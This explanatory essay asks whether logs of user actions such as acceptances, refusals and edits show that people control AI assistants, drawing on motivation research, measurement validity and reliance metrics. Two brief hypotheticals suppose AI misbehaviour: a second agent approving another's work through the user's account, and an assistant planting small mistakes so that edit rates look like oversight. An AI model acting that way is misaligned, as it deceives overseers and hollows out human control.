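# Behavioural proxies for user autonomy in AI systems: which logged actions show that a person is in control

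## What user autonomy means and what a log can record

User autonomy, as distinct from any autonomy of the software, means that people act on decisions they endorse as their own, whether or not they took advice to reach them. This has become a practical matter because AI assistants now draft messages, recommend decisions and carry out whole tasks for their users. These products also keep logs, which are time-stamped records of what the user and the system did, such as when a user accepted a suggestion, dismissed a warning or stopped a task halfway. Researchers, companies and regulators sometimes treat these records as evidence that the user was in control.

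Take a user who asks an email assistant for a reply to a colleague and sends the draft unchanged. The log entry might look like this:

```
draft shown   09:13:40
actor         user 4471
options       send / edit / discard
event         send, 09:14:22
outcome       message delivered, 0 characters changed
```

Suppose two people each produce this entry. Ana reads the draft twice, considers softening the second sentence, decides it says what she means and presses send. Ben spends the same 42 seconds packing his bag and sends the draft unread. Their entries are identical. Even knowing what each of them did isn't enough to conclude that Ana acted autonomously and Ben did not. Ben may have decided long ago, for good reasons, that routine replies don't deserve his attention, and Ana may have sent hers because her manager counts how often staff use the tool.

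### Endorsement is not independence

The account of autonomy behind these judgements comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Deci and Ryan (1987) start from the point that an action can be fully intentional and still not be self-determined. Some intentional actions express a choice; others come from pressure, and the pressure can sit inside the person as well as outside. Later work in this tradition grades motives by how far someone has taken a reason on as their own. With an external motive, Ana sends the draft to satisfy her manager. With an introjected one, she sends it because she would feel guilty about wasting time on a rewrite. With an identified motive she sends it because she values what it does. (The theory adds an integrated motive, which fits in with the rest of a person's values.)

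Independence means acting without relying on others or on a machine, and people often use the word as a synonym for autonomy. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) recount in *Autonomy in adolescence* that psychologists studying teenagers at first treated autonomy as independence, and saw the need for a second concept only after a long dispute about detachment from parents. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012) point out that a person can depend on others willingly or because someone forces them to.

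There is evidence that the two come apart in practice. A survey of 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), linked autonomy to well-being across the four cultures. A sharper test requires a separate measure of independence in the same people, and Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, took one. They gave questionnaires to 591 tenth-graders in Shanghai and in rural Shanggao, and dropped eight for missing answers. For each of 24 everyday issues, from pocket money to after-school courses, the students said who decides in their family, on a five-point scale from the parents alone to the student alone. That was the measure of independence. Each student then picked the three issues on which they decided most independently and rated possible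 reasons for deciding those alone, and did the same for the three issues they left most to their parents. The researchers turned each set of ratings into an index of endorsement:

index = (3 × identified) − (1 × introjected) − (2 × external)

Students' independence in making decisions correlated only weakly with the six kinds of motive (between .09 and −.28) and had no detectable relation to well-being (a standardised coefficient of −.02). Endorsement was related to well-being, both for the decisions students made themselves (.13) and more strongly for the ones they left to their parents (.26).

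This was a single self-report survey at one point in time, and the model explained 12% of the variation in well-being. The students were also fairly independent, averaging 4.12 out of 5, and a narrow spread of scores makes it harder for independence to correlate with anything. The distinction between who decided and why still matters for logs, because a log can at least partly record who decided, while Chen and colleagues had to ask the students why.

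Philosophers have argued for much the same separation. Brown (2024), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, considers patients who rely on doctors for beliefs they cannot check. Being autonomous involves connecting one's values to one's actions, and false beliefs break that connection. For example, a man who agrees to a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile has not decided autonomously, and a doctor's word is an adequate way for him to find out. Brown also draws on Gerald Dworkin, who objected that if autonomy required real independence, it would be incompatible with loyalty, commitment and love. Patients can also treat expert testimony as evidence, which they weigh or discard by their own standards.

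Medical expertise is often patchier than patients assume, and in practice patients find it hard not to defer to it. Brown counts this as a threat to autonomy whether or not patients know about the gaps. It seems reasonable to apply the same conditions to AI advice, so that deference looks autonomous when the user has some means of judging the source and could set the advice aside. Ben's log entry records a discard button but not whether he could judge the draft.

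Refusal looks like autonomy but may not be. In 1938 the psychologist Henry Murray defined the need for autonomy largely as an urge to resist influence and defy authority. Koestner and Losier (1996), in *Distinguishing Reactive versus Reflective Autonomy*, call this "reactive" autonomy. They contrast it with the "reflective" autonomy in Deci and Ryan's theory, where a person decides by weighing outside influences against their own interests. They gave 141 volunteers an established scale for each. The reactive scale scores the adjectives people choose to describe themselves, and counts "rebellious" and "headstrong" towards autonomy. The reflective scale asks how they would respond to scenarios such as losing a promotion to a colleague. The two scores correlated at .14, which is too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

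Reactive scores correlated at .31 with a tendency to organise one's behaviour around outside rewards and pressures. That fits Deci and Ryan's view that defiance can be as controlled as compliance, because someone who does the opposite of what they are told is still letting the instruction determine what they do. Some of the gap between the scales may come from their formats, since ticking adjectives and rating scenarios are different tasks. But when a user rejects every suggestion, the refusals alone don't show whether the user acted out of irritation or judgement.

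### Control, and the feeling of control

Control is the ability to determine what the system does, including to stop or change it. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) gives a test of this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over several steps. The test is whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what the agent does. A person can have all four abilities for a year without using any of them, and the log will not show that they had control throughout.

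An approval may cover less than it seems to. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the action that follows. If Ana approves the wording of a message while the assistant picks the recipients, she has controlled the text but not who receives it.

A person can also have either control or autonomy without the other. Ana has full control of the assistant when she sends the draft to please her manager, but little autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. Someone who installs software that locks them out of social media until evening gives up control for the afternoon to do what they think is worthwhile.

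The sense of agency is a separate concept because it is a feeling. One definition, from Lukoff and colleagues, is "an individual's experience of being the initiator of their actions in the world". It covers both the perception of control during an action and the later judgement that "I did that". The feeling usually accompanies real influence, but experiments can separate the two. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) describes two papers in which experimenters electrically stimulated people's muscles to make them respond to an event. When the stimulation was slightly delayed, participants felt more agency, although the machine still acted before they would have responded themselves.

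*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents that could not act alone with agents whose freedom to act depended on the risk involved. Users of the risk-dependent agents reported more control, despite having less direct oversight. The researchers suggest that constant requests for approval tire people out and give them responsibility without support. That is plausible, and earlier studies point the same way, but the researchers proposed it after seeing a result they call counterintuitive. A log full of approvals may therefore belong to a user who felt less in control than one who approved very little.

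### How researchers on human-computer interaction use the words

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) have not settled on one meaning of autonomy. Bennett and colleagues searched leading HCI venues for "agency" and "autonomy" and analysed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. Only 58 gave an explicit definition. Readers could infer a meaning from associated statements in another 47, and in 55 the meaning was less clear or inconsistent. Some papers used autonomy to mean nearly the same thing as independence.

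The reviewers sorted what the papers seemed to have in mind, with many papers falling under several headings:

| What the paper discusses | Papers |
|---|---|
| Carrying out actions oneself | 122 |
| Choosing and deciding | 99 |
| Outcomes that fit the user's own values and goals | 41 |
| How technology shapes those values and goals | 24 |
| Material ability to bring something about | 113 |
| The experience of agency or autonomy | 79 |

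Doing and choosing, the senses at the top of the list, are the ones that leave traces in a log. Fit with a person's values is closest to self-determination theory, but only about a quarter of the papers dealt with it. This emphasis may partly explain why people so readily infer control from logged clicks, though Bennett and colleagues do not make that argument. The counts are approximate because one reviewer coded the whole set and a second independently coded only 13 papers as a check. The search ended in May 2022, before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public.

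The reviewers observe that autonomy over a few minutes can conflict with autonomy over months. In one study, people blocked their own access to digital distractions to pursue longer-term goals, and a log of a single session would record only a failed attempt to open a site. The reviewers also warn that a feeling of autonomy can mask a loss of real influence. They cite a study of workers whose employers let them schedule their own tasks and make their own decisions. A log of that workplace would record many choices the workers made themselves, but the arrangement also led to stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

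### From a log entry to a claim about autonomy

A useful log holds at least the five things in Ana's entry: the event, the time, the actor, the options on screen and the outcome. These fields record less than their names suggest. Events are only the actions engineers chose to record, so reading, hesitating or asking a colleague usually produces no event. The actor is an account, which several people may share or an automated script may use. Some products do not store the options shown, which makes an acceptance hard to interpret, because pressing "accept" means little if the only alternative was to close the window. The outcome tends to be immediate, so Ana's entry shows that the message went out but not whether she was glad of it a week later.

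The log entry omits the person's reasons, the values behind them and the alternatives they considered and dropped. More detailed logging can capture only some of this. A product can ask users why they rejected a suggestion, but the logged answer is still a self-report, with the usual weaknesses. Full chat transcripts contain more, since people sometimes type what they want and why. A reader can also check them for signs of disempowerment, roughly the weakening of someone's control over their own beliefs, values or actions.

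A behavioural proxy is a recorded action that stands in for something nobody can observe directly, in this case autonomy. The share of drafts a user edits before sending could be one. How good a proxy it is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. A measure's name doesn't establish its validity. Koestner and Losier's two scales were both called autonomy but barely correlated. An analyst would want to know whether the edit rate rises when people endorse what they send, and whether it stays the same when only something else changes, such as the quality of the drafts or the time before the next meeting. If better drafts alone halve the rate, it is at least partly a measure of the drafts.

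Editing a draft, refusing a suggestion and starting a task unprompted are all closer to showing who decided than why. The Chinese survey gives a rough idea of how much information about motives a log of such actions can leave out. Its strongest correlation between independence and any single motive was −.28, which amounts to about 8% of shared variation. The survey was about family decisions, so the figure for an email assistant could be higher or lower. Finding out would take a study that recorded users' clicks and asked about their reasons.

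## Why a logged action is not yet evidence of intention

An analyst who claims from a log entry that Ana acted autonomously when she sent her draft is making three inferences: that she did something, that she decided to do it, and that she endorses the decision. Each inference rests on assumptions that the entry alone can't confirm.

| Inference | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
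| From event to behaviour | The system recorded the action correctly, its label means what it seems to mean, and Ana was the one who acted | A timer sent the draft while Ana was out of the room |
| From behaviour to decision | Ana noticed that she had a choice and meant to send this draft | She hit "send" while reaching for another window |
| From decision to autonomy | Ana endorses her reasons for sending it | She sent it to please her manager |

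Intention belongs to the decision, so proof that Ana meant to send the draft would still leave her autonomy open.

*Validity Issues in the Use of Social Network Analysis* (Howison, Wiggins and Crowston, 2011) describes this kind of argument as a chain of reasoning that has to run logically in both directions, from data to concept and back. The paper discusses research that infers social relationships from email archives and wikis. In one such chain, a researcher starts with sent emails, uses them to build a network of who spoke to whom, and ends with a claim about who holds power. People produce these records as a by-product of using a system that was not designed for research. The records also consist of single events, so the researcher has to do the summarising that a survey respondent would normally do.

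Some events have a more explicit meaning than others. In Howison and colleagues' example, a wedding is both an event and a declaration of a relationship, while a reply on a mailing list declares no relationship. Most clicks in an AI product are like the reply. A designer could ask users for a more explicit declaration, such as ticking a box beside the words "I have checked this and it is what I mean", but people tick boxes like that without reading them too.

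Inferring a concept such as user autonomy from a count of clicks requires a measurement model, even if nobody writes it down. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the term for a statistical model that links something unobservable to something observable. Anyone who uses income as a measure of socioeconomic status assumes that the two are equal or closely tied, and will underestimate the status of an artist with a small income and a large fortune. A company that presents its edit rate as a measure of user autonomy likewise assumes that edit rate and autonomy are equal or closely tied.

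A measure based on a bad assumption can mislead even when its data is accurate. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The models predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that the patients who cost the most had the greatest needs. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access, and in one model only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Comparing a doubtful measure with another helps only if they don't share the flaw. Two crime scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree even if both are wrong, and so would two versions of the edit rate.

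The inference from decision to autonomy is the hardest to check. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People "opt" when they confront a life-changing choice as their own, and "drift" when inertia or procedure carries them into it. Someone who follows a career path that an AI system ranked first, or who fails to appeal a decision, may appear to have opted. Ji is writing about rare, irreversible decisions, and few emails involve one, but the outward action can be the same whether a person opted or drifted. Software may also have helped form the intention. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers, found that interactive AI systems frequently help shape what users intend but rarely represent that intent in a form users can inspect or revise.

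### Inferring what people want from what they do

Economists call the assumption that choices show what people want "revealed preference". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this assumption with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

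They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one; otherwise the reflective side decides. The reflective side still wants more with probability *q* after each item. An item is worth *v* to it on average while its interest lasts, and the time would be worth *W* elsewhere. For a user who visits at all, this gives:

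```
expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
expected net benefit    = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
```

The left-hand terms cover the time when the user, on reflection, wants to be there, and the right-hand terms cover the items they then consume on impulse, each of which wastes *W*.

Let *v* be 2, *W* be 1, *q* be 0.8 and *p* be zero. The user looks at five items on average and gains 5. If the platform holds the user's considered interest for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.9, the average session doubles to ten items and the gain doubles to 10. If it instead makes the content more compulsive, so that *p* rises to 5/6, the average session also doubles, but the gain falls to zero. The platform sees the same average session length in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only *p*, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user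 with no net benefit. The platform in their model is trying to make users happy, so its mistake comes from how it interprets behaviour rather than from greed.

This result is theoretical, so it shows that the confusion can happen but not how often. It also treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. That assumption is close to the idea of endorsement in self-determination theory, and someone who thinks impulses deserve more respect could reject it.

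More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. The same three researchers and Jens Ludwig argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that it is possible to predict behaviour better without working out the mental state behind it. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can work out a distance from the time an echo takes to return only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Analysts need a comparable account of how mental states produce clicks, and mostly don't have one.

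### How far one action should move a judgement

Even without a full theory of the mind, an analyst can ask how much more often an action occurs when the user is in control than when the user isn't. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

```
likelihood ratio = P(action if user in control) / P(action if user not in control)
odds afterwards  = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose that in half of an email assistant's sessions the user is in control, meaning they know what the assistant is about to send and can change or stop it. Suppose also that users refuse a suggestion in 20% of those sessions and in 15% of the others. A refusal then raises the probability that the user was in control from 50% to only 57%, which is 20/(20 + 15).

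Now suppose that users correct a wrong date in the draft in 60% of the sessions where they are in control and in 15% of the others. The ratio is 4, so a correction raises the probability that the user is in control from 50% to 80%. Users who lack control are as unlikely to correct the date as to refuse, so the two actions differ as evidence only because users in control correct dates more often than they refuse. A session without a refusal lowers the probability only to about 48%, whereas a wrong date that goes out uncorrected lowers it to 32%.

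The probability that a user was in control also depends on how common control is across sessions. If users were in control in only 10% of sessions, a corrected date would raise the probability to 31%, so control would still be less likely than not. A likelihood ratio for control may not hold for autonomy. Staff who correct dates because their manager audits them may be in control of the message without being autonomous, so a correction with a ratio of 4 for control could have a ratio close to 1 for autonomy.

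A log alone can't show what percentage of sessions include a refusal when the user is in control and what percentage do when the user isn't. Researchers first have to find out which sessions the user controlled, for example through an experiment or an interview. The total number of refusals combines both kinds of session, so neither percentage can be calculated from it.

When a user repeats an action, we can multiply the ratios only if one instance doesn't make the next more or less likely, both among users who are in control and among users who aren't. Under that condition, ten refusals at 1.33 each would give a combined ratio of nearly 18 and a probability of 95%. But suppose Ben refuses everything because the suggestion box covers the text he is typing. His ten refusals have one cause, so the last nine add almost no evidence that he is in control. If the first refusal guaranteed the rest,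 the probability would stay at 57%.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people programming with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A test that treated every task as independent gave a probability of .023 that so large a gap would arise by chance. But 12 people had supplied the 24 tasks and six had supplied the 11. A test that accounted for this gave .046, just below the usual threshold of .05. The researchers based their conclusion on the second test and kept the first as a side check.

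### What else can produce the same log entry

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the engineers decided to count. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, logged how 55 programming students responded to one-line code suggestions. On average, a student accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then modified 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The researchers classed everything except unchanged acceptance as rejection, which is about 75% of responses by these averages. The share falls to about 50% if modifying a suggestion counts as using it, and to about 1% if only an explicit deletion counts as rejection. The "ignored" category itself combined different actions, including running the code, typing something else and clicking elsewhere.

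Labels can also mislead. Howison and colleagues describe open-source projects where developers fill in a bug report's "assigned-to" field only after someone has finished the work, to avoid discouraging others from trying. Some refusals produce no event. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing about social media with an autocomplete assistant, one participant typed fast to keep the assistant from offering ideas. This was a deliberate refusal, but software can't log a response to a suggestion it never displayed.

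The options on screen also affect the count. The experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions on their own proposals. Some students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, while others first chose between accepting all, rejecting all and accepting some. Eight acceptances could therefore represent eight decisions or a single click. One group also had to write a short reason for every acceptance or rejection. If a product required a reason only for rejections, rejecting would take more effort than accepting, and the acceptance rate would partly reflect people's reluctance to write reasons.

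Users may not realise that they have a choice. Some of the writers in *Reactive Writers* treated the suggested text as the default and didn't see including it as an explicit choice. An approval may also cover only part of what an agent goes on to do, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems and intervene well, rather than by whether there is an approval button.

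Logs can also record automated actions as if a person had taken them. Howison and colleagues describe a project that imported its old bug reports in bulk. The import gave each report nearly identical opening and closing times, so the developers appeared to have resolved hundreds of bugs within minutes of opening them. An email assistant could create a similar false impression if it sent drafts automatically after 30 seconds and logged each one as "send". So could a second AI agent that approved the first one's work through Ana's account. In either case, the likelihood ratio for Ana's control has no proper meaning until the analyst separates her actions from the automated ones.

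Even when the right person acts on a clear choice, habit, tiredness or irritation can produce the same click as judgement. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook which found that its main feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower than users' stated preferences would justify. Facebook's friend recommendations, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show this pattern, which suggests that the feed had learned from automatic clicks. A laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias supported this explanation. The article also cites research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. Reactance, the urge to push back when something seems to threaten one's freedom, leads people to refuse instead. When studies record doctors overriding hospital alerts, the overrides are ambiguous in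 the same way.

Prompts are also hard to interpret. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom associated short prompts with not thinking. The researchers concluded that a short prompt could equally come from someone who had specified the task efficiently.

Users' behaviour can also change because the system has changed. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, varied how long a coding assistant waited before making a suggestion. Among nine active developers, acceptance was 4.9% with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to recent responses. "Blind rejections", in which a developer dismissed a suggestion unread, often because it arrived just as they resumed typing, fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. An analyst who treated rejection as a sign of control would conclude that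 these developers had been giving up control for two months. The phases ran one after another, so growing familiarity with the tool may explain part of the rise in acceptance, but that wouldn't be a loss of control either.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% when another coding assistant became more selective about which suggestions it showed. The number of accepted suggestions rose only from 427 to 486, so the rate rose mainly because the assistant showed 1,422 suggestions instead of 2,319. (The paper's significance tests treat each suggestion as independent, which probably overstates the certainty of the results.) A change in record-keeping can also change the figures even if behaviour stays the same. SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source projects, redesigned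 its usage statistics in 2007 and 2010, and Howison and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake such a change for a change in what people do.

Finally, a measure can stop working once people have a reason to raise it. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that scored teachers by changes in their students' test results and used the scores to decide on resources and jobs. Schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. If Ana's employer required staff to edit at least a fifth of AI drafts as proof of human oversight, some of them would add a comma and press send. Those edits would raise the edit rate among people who hadn't read the draft, and the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1. A company could produce the same result itself by having the assistant leave small mistakes for people to fix.

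### What logs do better than memory

Defenders of log analysis can partly answer this by pointing out that logs can cover every user of a system without interrupting anyone, and that they don't depend on memory. Howison and colleagues cite research showing that people are poor at reporting discrete interactions, though generally good at recalling long-term social patterns. Ana could probably tell an interviewer whether she usually reads her drafts, but she is unlikely to know how many she discarded in March, so the log is the better source for that count.

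Logged actions can also provide information about mental states when researchers have something to compare them with, such as users' own reports. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses logs to predict how satisfied people are with AI-written search summaries. Its signals include how long a summary stays on screen, which documents people click and whether they rephrase the query. The researchers chose these signals because earlier studies had found that they correlate with satisfaction.

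*The Inversion Problem* recommends this approach more generally. A company can survey a small sample of users, learn how their behaviour relates to what they say they want on reflection, and apply the result to similar users it didn't survey. It can also compare actions that differ in how automatic they are, since finishing an article probably takes more deliberation than clicking on it. The inference can be useful without being perfect. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on search results partly because those results are near the top of the page, and engineers improved rankings by correcting for this, without knowing much else about what searchers were thinking.

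Howison and colleagues also suggest easier precautions. Researchers can perform test actions and see what the system records, read events in sequence to reconstruct what happened, and show users their own records in interviews to help them recall details. With an email assistant, an analyst could send one draft deliberately, let another go out on a timer, and check whether the two log entries differ. The analyst would need to repeat the test after each major update, because a relationship between clicks and control that held in one version may not hold in the next.

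## Refusing and accepting suggestions

The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions that users accept divided by the number they see. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which found that the acceptance rate for AI code suggestions predicted programmers' perceived productivity more reliably than the alternative measures did. This is not evidence that the rate measures autonomy or control, because a programmer can feel productive while accepting code unread.

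The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the suggestions were good or what users would have done without them. Research on reliance tries to add both. Reliance means acting on a system's advice, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. Someone who distrusts a bank adviser can still follow the advice because it seems the best option. Researchers call reliance "appropriate" when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

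### Recording the user's own answer first

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to record the user's own answer, or prior judgement, before the advice appears. This method comes from psychological research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses it to study AI advice. Participants read a profile of someone, made a binary prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

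Suppose Ana and Ben do a similar task at work. Each handles 100 customer emails and decides whether the company's rules entitle the customer to a refund. Every email has a right answer, yes or no. For each email, they enter their own answer, see the assistant's, and then enter a final answer.

| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
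| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 27 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 8 |

Ana and Ben each refuse the assistant's advice 12 times, so their refusal rates are identical. But nine of Ana's refusals are of wrong advice, and only two of Ben's are. Four standard measures, in the form that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use them, come out of the same table:

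```
agreement fraction           = final answers that match the advice / all decisions
switch fraction              = switches to the advice / initial disagreements
relative AI reliance (RAIR)  = switches to right advice /
                               cases where the user was wrong and the advice right
relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice /
                               cases where the user was right and the advice wrong
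```

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) states explicitly that only the user's prior judgement and the advice determine which cases count in the last two denominators, regardless of the user's final decision.

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 88/100 = 0.88 | 88/100 = 0.88 |
| Switch fraction | 28/40 = 0.70 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 27/30 = 0.90 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
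| Relative self-reliance | 9/10 = 0.90 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Final answers that are right | 86/100 | 72/100 |

Agreement and switching can't distinguish the two users because neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. The assistant was right 80 times out of 100. Ana did better than that, but Ben would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two kinds of reliance into one score by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A score of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Ana scores 0.90/0.10, which is 9. Ben scores 0.67/0.80, or about 0.8, so he is slightly more likely to follow the assistant when it is wrong than when it is right. The score has the same form as a likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly an acceptance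 indicates that the advice was right, but does not directly measure whether the user was in control.

An ordinary product log would record the advice and the user's final answer, but not the user's answer before seeing the advice. Ana's log would show 88 acceptances, without separating the 60 where the advice matched what she had already decided from the 28 where it changed her mind. An auditor who knew the right answers would see that she accepted wrong advice 11 times out of 20 and might think her careless, but would not see that she had already made 10 of those mistakes before the assistant showed her anything. Schemmer and colleagues think this distinction matters ethically, because a person whom an AI system leads into a mistake is in a different position from one who would have made it alone.

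Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the advice matches the person's prior judgement, because if the answer is the same at all three steps, there is no objective way to say whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. This exclusion misses the possibility that advice confirming an answer may still stop someone from checking it again. Asking for confidence twice, as in *More Isn't Always Better*, could reveal part of that effect.

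Relative self-reliance therefore counts only cases where the advice was wrong and the user's own first answer was right. Ana's score is based on ten emails, so one different decision would change it by a tenth. Published experiments can have even fewer decisions per person. He and colleagues gave people batches of six logic questions, with misleading advice on two. A person's score for a batch was based on at most two decisions, and on none if their first answers to both questions were wrong. Scores based on so few decisions describe a group of users much better than they describe any one user.

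For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

```
weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)
```

If Ana estimates that a project will take 40 hours, the assistant suggests 60, and she settles on 55, the weight she gave the advice is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.75. This means that she moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the assistant's. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice.

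The measure can take extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. Bo and colleagues showed people photographs of jars and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans each one held. In their example, a switch from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 produces a weight of −69.3. They excluded weights above 5 or below −5. Analysts also have to decide how much movement counts as reliance. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement towards it counts, 60.7% if they must move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they must adopt it almost exactly.

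### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that measured whether people's reliance on AI advice was appropriate. Their searches returned 729 results, of which they kept 22. They found three views of what appropriate reliance is, and the ten emails that both Ana and the assistant got wrong show how far the views differ:

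| View | Studies | How it classes a mistake that the user and the AI shared from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | Over-reliance |
| Appropriateness | 10 | Leaves it out |
| Dominance | 2 | Detrimental reliance |

In the traditional view, over-reliance is measured by comparing the final decision with the advice, so following wrong advice always counts as over-reliance. By this measure, Ana over-relied in 55% of the cases where the assistant was wrong. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, would put her figure at 10%. The dominance view is based on whether the technology's influence makes a decision better or worse. Under this view, a switch from a wrong answer to right advice is "beneficial over-reliance", a term that will confuse anyone who thinks of over-reliance as a fault. Readers who see that a product "reduced over-reliance" would need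 to know which definition the researchers used.

Twenty of the 22 studies collected a prior judgement in at least one experiment. Four showed the advice together with the task, and two of those also included a version that asked for a judgement first. Collecting a prior judgement is probably less common in the wider field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The review's appendix inverts the formula for weight of advice, which would turn Ana's 0.75 into 1.33.

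Twenty of the studies relied on people without expertise in the task, mostly paid online workers, and seven simulated the AI system. Most of the studies measured one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence about someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year and has learned where it tends to go wrong.

### How asking first changes the task

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion affects how they respond to it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this effect in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's conclusions with the image. The other made a provisional diagnosis first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's conclusions and could revise the diagnosis.

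The radiologists who diagnosed first agreed less with the AI whether or not it was right, and they rarely changed their minds when it disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases, and they rated the AI as less useful. The other group's closer agreement brought only a marginal gain in accuracy, even though the AI outperformed the radiologists, because they followed its mistakes too. For critical or life-threatening findings the order made little difference. (The "right" diagnoses were majority votes among 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the images were ones on which those experts had tended to disagree.)

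According to psychologists, people stick to an answer they have committed to partly because reopening a finished analysis takes effort and partly because they look for evidence that confirms their answer. Fogliato and colleagues studied few people, but others have found similar results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier research showing that asking people for their own answer before showing them advice reduces their reliance on wrong advice, and that experts who decide first make less use of AI advice even when it is more accurate than they are.

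Not asking for an answer before showing the advice can distort behaviour too. Bo and colleagues argue that paid participants who see the advice straight away have little reason to engage with the problem, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. They asked for a first answer to imitate a student who tries a question before checking with a chatbot. They paid a bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct final one, which gives people less reason to type just anything and wait for the advice.

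A company can't use figures from a version of its product that asks for the user's judgement first to describe the version that doesn't. In the ordinary version, Ana might refuse fewer than nine of the ten wrong answers, since she wouldn't have committed herself to the right answers beforehand. The company could ask for a prior judgement in a random 2% of sessions and compare the acceptance rate there with the rate in the rest. The gap would show how much the question changes people's behaviour.

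### More refusals without better judgement

A product can raise the refusal rate without helping people tell right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two logic questions each from an American law school admission test, as well as the two jars. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers made it wrong about half the time on the logic questions. Participants answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly before seeing the advice and 46.1% after. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either their first answer or the advice was correct.

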